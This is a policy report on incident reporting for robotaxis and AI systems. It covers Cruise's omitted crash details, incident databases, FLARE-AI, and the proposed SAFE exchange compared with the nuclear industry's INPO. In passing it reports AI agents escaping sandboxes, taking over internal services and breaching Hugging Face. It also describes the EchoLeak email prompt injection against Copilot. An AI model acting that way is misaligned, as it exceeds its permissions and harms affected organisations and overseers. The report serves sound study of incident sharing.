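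By the next morning, Cruise had video of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Staff did not mention it in those meetings. They intended to show it by playing the video, but poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. The written reports Cruise filed with NHTSA after one day and ten days left the dragging out. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging.

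California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses robotaxis, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had already shown the department everything. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and made the omission public.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
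|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting, including miles driven |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement to defer prosecution |

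Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, and NHTSA's share was roughly 1% of the current maximum fine. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. For a company that depends on a licence, the threat of losing it is probably a stronger reason to report honestly than the threat of a fine.

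The reporting requirement led the company to file a report within a day, but the report was not honest. Because reporting was mandatory, the omission could be punished, which would be harder if a company left the same fact out of a voluntary feed. The omission came to light because there was a video and a second authority compared accounts, much as Hugging Face's evidence limited what OpenAI could leave out. In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of reports, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that the agency already checks police reports, news coverage and complaints. Those checks work best for crashes on public streets and would work less well for an AI developer's internal tests, which usually have no bystanders.

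### Redaction and lobbying

Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the account of the crash. NHTSA asks them to mark only the specific words that need protection, but Tesla withholds the account in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, by Lambert's count, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla's release of its accounts of robotaxi crashes did not change this.

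Tesla argued that publishing its robotaxi data would harm it financially because competitors could use the data to judge its progress. This may be true, but Waymo and other robotaxi companies accept the same risk. A field properly claimed as confidential stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim, so a company that claims every field benefits from any delay. NHTSA still sees the full text, so the redactions do little to stop it from finding defects, but they stop other manufacturers from learning what happened. Lambert has begun matching the unredacted fields with local news reports to identify fatal crashes one by one.

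Companies have also tried to change the order. The 2023 amendment included some changes that the industry had originally sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In December 2024, Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the order. Tesla opposed the order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was then a close adviser to Trump. In April 2025, NHTSA kept the order but significantly eased some of the duties it imposes, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

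The official reasons in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* are partly convincing. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. Duplicate reports from a car's maker and its operator added little and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA also noted that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. But Cruise did that too, so direct contact is a poor substitute for a full written report.

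There is a weaker case for dropping reports of Level 2 crashes in which a car is only towed away. NHTSA says that systems with more control over the car need closer oversight, but this does not show that the dropped reports were useless. Tesla files most Level 2 reports, so it probably gained the most from the change. That is consistent with regulatory capture but does not prove it, and NHTSA has since refused larger requests from the industry. In 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked it to end Level 2 reporting, which would remove about 40% of the expected new reports, and to cut the 30-second window to five seconds. NHTSA rejected both requests. It also turned down requests for near-miss reports because of the added burden.

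### From one company's crash to another's cars

There appears to be no documented case of a company fixing its vehicles because of another company's report under the order. Engineers may read the spreadsheet and act on it without saying so. But the order is meant to help NHTSA find defects in each company's products, and the usual remedy is a recall by that company alone.

A robotaxi from one company hit a type of obstacle that had already led to a public recall at another. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis because cars running its earlier software could hit chains and gates. Four months later, a Tesla robotaxi hit a metal chain at the entrance to a car park. The two companies use different sensors and software, so Waymo's fix might not have helped Tesla, but Tesla could have learned from the recall that chains were worth testing for.

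NHTSA came closest to passing on a shared lesson in July 2026, when it wrote to the industry about driverless cars that blocked ambulances or drove into emergency scenes. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), NHTSA called on all developers to fix the problem but identified no specific incidents in the letter. The crash reports were probably not the letter's main source, because a car can block an ambulance without crashing.

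NHTSA now plans to set standards for how automated vehicles behave, with tests that every manufacturer would have to pass. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the plan follows several incidents, including Waymo's recall of thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed. Such standards could require every manufacturer to prevent a failure first seen in one company's cars, but NHTSA aims only to finish them before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

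## Public incident databases and reports from outsiders

California and the EU keep the reports they receive confidential, and NHTSA's spreadsheet covers only cars. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, cover AI of every kind, but neither can compel anyone to report. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news.

### From an event to an entry

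Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in late 2018 as a spreadsheet modeled on aviation's accident records. Anyone can now submit a news article, official notice or other public document through its website. Editors decide whether the event is an alleged harm or near harm, then either open a new numbered incident or attach the document to an existing one. The database held 6,173 of these documents by May 2026, according to McGregor's slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). In mid-November, the newest incident on the database's front page was number 1828.

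The editors also search for incidents themselves, which affects what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Atherton, the lead editor, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, more than the 11 in the category for AI agents and cybersecurity. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, but his search preserved events that the international press had mostly ignored.

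The OECD's monitor takes articles from Event Registry, a news data service, and groups those about the same event. An AI model then sorts each event into one of five categories: incident, hazard, complementary information, beneficial use or unrelated. It also writes a short explanation. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly 1,900 more than in mid-September.

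That is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but the totals measure different things. For example, the OECD's model labelled as a hazard an article about how people might misuse AI for espionage, disinformation and cyberattacks. The article described no incident or near miss, so the entry is only a warning.

The time from event to entry varies enormously. These examples from the AI Incident Database use the date shown beside each report, or the period in which the editors added the incident:

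| Event | When it happened | Entry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving bus hits a wall in Toyooka, Japan | 9 November 2026 | 14 November 2026 | 5 days |
| AI agents attempt exploits on Epoch AI's website | Late October 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Prosecutors in Taipei indict a voice-cloning scam ring | 2 September 2026 | 14 November 2026 | 73 days |
| Police in Maryland arrest a woman after a facial recognition error | June 2021 | May to July 2026 | About 5 years |

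*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between an incident and its report. For self-driving cars, the mean was 170 days. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the median after 2021 was one day. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few very late reports raise the mean. The paper's fitted curve for the driving delays implies a median of about 17 days.

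Operators can subscribe to notices of new incidents, so they can learn of an incident soon after it is entered in a database. But an entry does not show whether any other operator changed its practice.

### What an outsider cannot see

Public reports rarely explain why an AI system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of evidence that investigators need and public incident databases lack: logs of what the agent read and did, details of the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

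Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, much like the web page that fooled the shop's agent. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public record does not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden command for its user's request, or recognised it as an intruder's and complied anyway. Another operator might need a different fix in each case, and could not tell from a database entry which one it needed.

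This evidence may also disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If an investigator first learned of an incident from an entry made 73 days after it happened, the ordinary logs could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer where agents handle money or do other risky tasks. They would include only redacted logs in the incident report and give investigators the rest on request. That would protect users' privacy better than publishing everything, but the developer would have to trust the investigator or be obliged to comply.

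### Treating incident counts like disease data

Health agencies also work with incomplete counts, because testing varies, reports arrive late and press attention changes how many cases come to light. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, borrow their methods. They adjust the number of incidents for three things:

1. **Delay.** They estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear in reports.
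2. **Exposure.** They allow for how much people use the technology. For cars they use miles driven. For deepfakes they use the stars that programmers have given to eight popular tools on the software site GitHub.
3. **Attention.** For deepfakes, they remove the part of any rise that follows the number of Google searches for the word.

They then try to place each type of incident in one of six phases.

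| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, perhaps because nobody has noticed any |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents increase faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a persistently high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but are less frequent and less severe |
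| Rare, mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are few and mild |

A government could respond to each phase differently, for example by watching a rare problem and ordering audits for one that is spreading.

Self-driving cars offer a way to check the method, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The two series had a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Allowing for late press reports raised the correlation to only 0.20.

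The phases matched no better. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is therefore

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.06,

where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. California's file includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, while the database includes Teslas and crashes in other states. Even so, the signal in the database's counts is too weak for a regulator to judge whether self-driving cars are becoming more or less dangerous.

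Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot determine the phase from these counts alone, and they propose using panels of experts instead. To demonstrate this, they read the reports on driverless cars in California and picked three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The choices are sensible, but the researchers already had the state's collision data, so the test was not blind. They also acknowledge that these events mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

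Nobody keeps an official count of deepfakes. After the adjustments, the number of deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022, before the surge in raw counts in 2023, and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. This result held when the researchers varied their settings. Under their six-phase rules, the later period qualified as "endemic, mitigated", but they labelled it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the underlying risk. GitHub stars are also a crude guide to how many people make deepfakes. The biased counts can therefore support the claim that reported harm rose and stayed higher, but they can't be used to estimate anyone's chance of being harmed.

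### Problems with the records themselves

Better statistics cannot make up for records that describe different things. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed how governments and independent groups handle AI incidents and found open problems at every stage.

| Stage | Main open problems |
|---|---|
| Definition | Where a near miss ends and an incident begins; whether a repeated failure counts once or many times |
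| Classification | Finding categories that stay useful as the technology changes |
| Monitoring | Dividing responsibility when several companies each see part of the evidence; protecting users' privacy |
| Reporting | Agreeing what reports are for, what the first one must contain and how to support volunteers |
| Analysis | Spotting early signs of new kinds of failure |

The AI Incident Database has the counting problem. Its editors made one entry when Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but two when scammers used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to cheat two families in Florida. Each choice is defensible, but the number of entries is a poor measure of harm.

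Dates cause similar trouble. The European Commission's draft form includes a question about when an incident ended, which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Researchers cannot measure learning time across many incidents unless reporters define dates the same way.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that several classification schemes can coexist because the cause of a failure and the harm it did are separate questions. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Language models could do this cheaply. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify the database's reports, and a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers. However, even a perfect classifier could not identify a cause that the original article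 left out.

### FLARE-AI: one report, several recipients

The databases rely mostly on published accounts of failures. A researcher who finds a flaw by testing could warn operators earlier, but has to work out whom to tell. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an organised process for disclosing AI flaws, like the one for software vulnerabilities. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a fuller proposal by 34 authors, called for protection for independent researchers and shared systems for reporting and coordination. Myers reported for Stanford that the team planned a prototype website and was discussing a pilot of a "Disclosure Coordination Center".

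The website appeared in mid-2026 as FLARE-AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the user had accessed it, details developers need to reproduce the flaw. The survey found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

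Suppose a researcher discovers that the same hidden text can hijack agents from five companies. With FLARE-AI, the researcher:

1. answers three yes-or-no questions, on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material
2. completes six required fields, with up to 30 available for more detail
3. downloads a report in a standard format that software can read
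4. chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it.

If the case involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence, FLARE-AI directs the researcher to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

FLARE-AI keeps the existing reporting channels but replaces the repeated form-filling. Without it, a researcher might need a day or more to warn a dozen organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). In its federated design, the reporter picks the recipients, each recipient decides what to do, and FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally. A developer cannot stop a warning from reaching its competitors, and reports that people had already downloaded or sent would survive the loss of the website.

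The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the OECD and the AI Incident Database. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps software companies coordinate fixes, also took part. Carnegie Mellon University, which houses the centre, says the recipient of a report can either fix the flaw itself or coordinate a response among the affected companies.

When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had tried prototypes with security researchers, but had not yet measured whether the system led to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI also does not prepare reports in the form that regulators such as the EU AI Office require.

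Wide distribution increases the risk that an unfixed flaw will leak, and a false report sent to dozens of organisations would waste time at all of them. Small developers may also lack the staff to connect their systems to the common format. A form cannot give researchers the legal protection called for in the 2025 proposal.

### Money, influence and silence from operators

No AI company can veto an entry in the AI Incident Database. This independence is its main advantage over anything operators publish about themselves, but the database has a small budget. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that hosting costs jumped in December 2025 as traffic grew. McGregor was seeking sponsors among companies that sell AI governance and compliance services, and offering them "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to its data.

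Such sponsors could capture the database, because they sell protection against AI failures and could benefit from a longer or more alarming list, or from more attention to the risks their products address. Anyone can compare an entry with its sources, which limits this danger. Anyone can also download the whole database, so the existing record could survive if the money for editors ran out, but copies alone would not add new incidents. The OECD's monitor depends less on editors and donors, but it too would miss whatever its news supplier or the press failed to cover.

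The press also amplifies the editors' judgements. In early 2026, a post on the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". The description may well have been right, but the headline made an informal post sound like research.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that companies and governments have not built and shared their own collections in the way he had hoped. He mainly blames the fear of lawsuits. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but are not labeled as harm.

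He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because they already know how to share information about software vulnerabilities and meet less political resistance there. A narrow start is more likely to succeed, but it would leave out harms such as dangerous advice from a chatbot. He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to liability. This could make each company's own products safer, but other operators would still have to wait for press reports to learn what went wrong.

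## SAFE: an incident exchange run by companies

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would use it to tell one another confidentially about failures, so they would not have to wait for press reports. The alliance, a coalition of technology companies, was then eight days old. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment.

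### Reports, deadlines and evidence

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE's members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Operators would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an operator that believed the target was a simulation would still have to report. This covers Anthropic's three incidents, which began with a mistaken belief that the test environment was sealed. The draft would also cover the Hugging Face breach, which California's law did not cover. But the listed events all concern security, so hiring software that rejects applicants because of their ethnic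 background would fall outside SAFE.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data it may have exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports on its progress in fixing the problem |

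The public would see only the 30-day report. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, notes that this report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company under investigation could have grounds to delay it.

OpenAI discovered on Sunday 5 July 2026 that its agents had taken over an internal service. If OpenAI had belonged to SAFE and this had counted as a near miss, its report would have been due by Thursday 9 July, two days before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. SAFE would then have had two days, with a weekend approaching, to understand the report and warn others. The publicly described deadlines apply only to members and don't limit how long SAFE itself may take.

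Members would also preserve the evidence that investigators need, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Ezell and colleagues found that public databases lack this kind of information. The software that runs an agent can record all its actions, and Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared this software to an aircraft's flight recorder.

SAFE would analyse the reports, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend better ones, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). It could also publish tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies, which operators could apply faster than a written lesson. The draft's principles separate learning from enforcement, so SAFE would not punish anyone, although members would keep their existing legal duties. Under another principle, member sovereignty, each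 company would decide what to do with a recommendation. These principles make joining less risky, but a member could report the same failure repeatedly without SAFE requiring it to fix the problem.

SAFE has no results yet. In September, the main page of the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments, and there is no public sign that SAFE has started taking reports since then.

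### The missing developers

The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first eight days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models, contributed software to it, and the members also include businesses such as Visa and Capital One. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by then, and none appears to have joined since.

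Most of the agent incidents of 2026 involved models from those three companies. Hugging Face is a member of SAFE and could have reported its own breach there. SAFE probably would not have learned of Anthropic's tests or the Medicare breach, because the victims had apparently not noticed them.

If the three absent developers accounted for half of all relevant failures and nobody else reported those failures, SAFE could cover at most 50% of relevant failures, however honest its members were. In the example with twenty operators, a system with 50% coverage that warned everyone within two days would leave about 9.7 expected repeats per failure, compared with 7.7 for the slower system with 90% coverage.

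The gap is probably smaller for failures in everyday use. A bank that runs an agent on an OpenAI or Anthropic model could report what the agent did, even if the developer didn't belong to SAFE. But the bank can't see the developer's internal tests, where the most alarming behaviour of 2026 began.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not said publicly why they stayed out, but the alliance's purpose may be part of the explanation. It campaigns for open models, which anyone can inspect and adapt, and describes them as foundational to secure AI. All three companies keep their most capable models closed. Nvidia, one of the alliance's most prominent members, sells chips to almost everyone and gains when more companies can build AI. Under the draft, SAFE will treat open and closed models alike, and no single vendor will control its findings. Even so, the three companies may hesitate to send their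 most embarrassing records to a body founded by advocates of a rival approach.

### A smaller channel among the leading developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have a confidential channel of their own. They founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, with Microsoft in 2023, and Amazon and Meta also belong. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

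- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in advanced models, including "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and information about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

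The agreement also allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, evaluating models or preparing for incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. This addresses one of the worries Kolt and colleagues identified, that a report might reveal commercial secrets to a competitor. A company could still find it hard to prove that a rival had used a report to improve a product.

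Evidence that the channel works comes mainly from the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped their efforts to make their models safer. They had also produced guidance and test data for handling biology and computer security prompts that could serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes. But the Forum did not publish the number of reports, how long they took to arrive or an example of a specific fix. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had already found the details of the channel's use unclear.

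In one publicly reported use, the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models by collecting their answers in bulk, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. Such copying may have safety consequences, but it also threatens the companies' income. The companies can share information about these attempts much more easily than about their own failures, because they all have an interest in stopping the copying and a company that reports an attempt admits no fault.

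The Hugging Face breach was a harder test of the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been in it for over a year when OpenAI's staff first saw agents breaking their limits. Yet Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure in July led it to search its own records. Either OpenAI did not share the early signs through the Forum, or it did and they did not prompt Anthropic to look. The first is more likely, because OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood what the signs meant.

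The Frontier Model Forum's slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), make clear that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The Forum argues that governments should define reportable incidents narrowly and generally leave near misses to voluntary channels, because broad duties would produce too many reports and discourage companies from sharing early signs. The concern about volume is reasonable, but the Forum is funded and governed by the companies that would have to file the reports, and their voluntary channel has not published enough to show that it can be trusted with near misses.

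### An official sharing centre and its legal obstacles

Many American industries share warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that collects threat reports and passes them to other companies and to government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC, which would be the first to cover a technology rather than a sector such as finance or energy. In February 2026 a draft plan was still circulating among federal agencies, with no launch date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the government wanted to get the centre right so that companies would not feel the need to create a parallel group. The alliance proposed SAFE six months later.

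In July the White House announced another body, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In November Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was missing from the administration's main AI group. Experts told Geller that this could make it harder to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA remains involved, since it was one of the agencies behind the voluntary incident practices published in October, but it is unclear who would now launch an AI centre.

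*AI Security Priorities* makes the fullest case outside government for an incident exchange. For the paper, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked ways to improve AI security. They placed sharing information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper argues that AI changes so quickly that a vulnerability may lose its relevance within months, so a warning has less time to be useful than in other industries. It proposes a professional body to serve AI developers, major users of AI and government.

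*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a narrower membership of leading developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. A small group could probably exchange sensitive details more freely. But most businesses that run agents would not receive the centre's warnings unless it also published them.

Competition law is an obstacle for any of these bodies. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what cooperation the law allows, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The main protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which includes an antitrust exemption and keeps some shared information confidential. *AI Integrity* argues that such protection might not cover attacks specific to AI, such as planting harmful examples in a model's training data, and recommends that the government create an explicit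 safe harbour.

Existing protection is also temporary. The 2015 law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it retroactively in February 2026, but only until the end of September 2026, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. In mid-November it was again close to expiring, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported. An exchange that relied on this exemption could lose much of its material whenever Congress missed a deadline, because lawyers would advise companies to stop sending reports.

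Antitrust law is probably the easier problem, though. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are direct competitors, and they have shared information for more than a year under rules that their lawyers accepted. Liability is harder because rules about what members may discuss do not stop a court from demanding their records. SAFE has no safe harbour, and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short commentary on the draft, points out that an injured party's lawyer can request the records a member preserves for SAFE. Companies keep many of these logs anyway, and destroying them once a lawsuit is likely can be illegal. The added risk comes mostly from logs that a company would otherwise have deleted and from the candid analysis written for SAFE.

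The alliance expects companies to take part regardless, because security teams are used to exchanging information about attackers. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been very little pushback. However, reporting an incident involving its own agent embarrasses a company in a way that sharing information about an attacker usually does not. Soriano also helps run security at Nvidia, which helped draft the proposal, and the developers with the most to report are not members.

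### Confidential reports and public lessons

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN Development Programme official, supports the idea of SAFE but objects to how the draft distributes influence. His CircleID essay, *Safe for Whom?*, compares SAFE with its inspiration, NASA's reporting system for pilots. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, whereas SAFE would belong to its participants. Governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to any international public institution.

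Accascina argues that whoever runs the exchange will shape what counts as an incident and which evidence matters, and that these choices become hard to change. He points to the internet's system of names and addresses. The US government began to hand its coordination to a private body in 1998, and settling that body's international standing took until 2016. He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help design the categories and spread the lessons, but he does not want governments to have a veto or to read confidential reports.

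He also worries that only members may learn the lessons. People everywhere download and run AI models, so outsiders could keep making mistakes that members already understand. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow exceptions that expire and are open to review. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether to publish.

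This is a better rule than the draft's, under which publication depends on what is "appropriate". It would put little burden on members, since a lesson such as "check that the test network is really disconnected" need not identify the company that learned it. International representation is less urgent. An exchange without the three leading American developers lacks evidence more than legitimacy, and a long negotiation over seats could delay the exchange further.

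A reader of the essay, Justin Flores, raised a more basic objection. Pilots report partly because reporting limits their punishment, and he doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same deal after a summer of escapes. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft stray even if no one reports it, but outsiders usually can't see inside an AI company. He asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina replied that it would at least offer a common system of record where none exists.

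He is right that a partial record can be useful. If five members report that agents escaped through the same kind of software, the others can check their own systems, even if fifty more cases remain hidden. But a partial record is a poor basis for reassurance, because a low number of reports could mean that few failures occurred or that few companies reported them. A company could also cite its membership to argue that lawmakers need not make reporting mandatory. An imperfect exchange is still better than none, provided that governments don't treat it as a substitute for their own powers.

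### The nuclear industry's exchange

American nuclear companies have run a similar exchange since 1979, and its history suggests some of what SAFE would need. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send new instructions to its customers. The company had still not done so 18 months later, when a valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

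The presidential commission that investigated the accident called on the industry to set its own safety standards and check that companies met them. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO collects reports of events at the plants, analyses them and sends the important lessons to all its members. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant and checks, among other things, whether it has acted on earlier lessons. The SAFE draft includes no comparable checks, and without them the people running an exchange cannot tell whether a warning has changed anyone's practice.

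Several pressures make companies take the inspections seriously. INPO grades each plant and discloses the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so a poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers. The insurer that the companies jointly own requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond the first layer of insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

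The book also describes the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with too little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's leadership, and the company's president and chairman both left in 1988. INPO could help to remove the executives, but only after a regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

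Safety improved greatly over this period. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had less than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because no group of similar American reactors stayed outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, since a plant earns more when it runs without interruption.

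INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in the years it took to develop.

Secrecy has been part of the design from the start. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's event reports from a public interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Everyone who runs an American reactor still receives the lessons that INPO keeps confidential. Most AI operators belong to no exchange, so the same rule would do much more harm in AI.

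### Which of these conditions AI lacks

| Condition | US nuclear power | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every operator of a commercial reactor | SAFE's backers exclude three leading developers; the Forum has six members |
| Peer inspection | About every two years | No regular inspections; some companies invite outside reviewers |
| Shared event reports | To all members, with checks on what they did | SAFE is a draft; the Forum publishes little about its exchanges |
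| Pressure among chief executives | Grades disclosed at a private meeting | No common grades |
| Insurance | Premiums depend partly on the grades | No known link between premiums and an exchange |
| Regulator | Can shut down a reactor | The EU can restrict a model; the US has no federal licence to withdraw |

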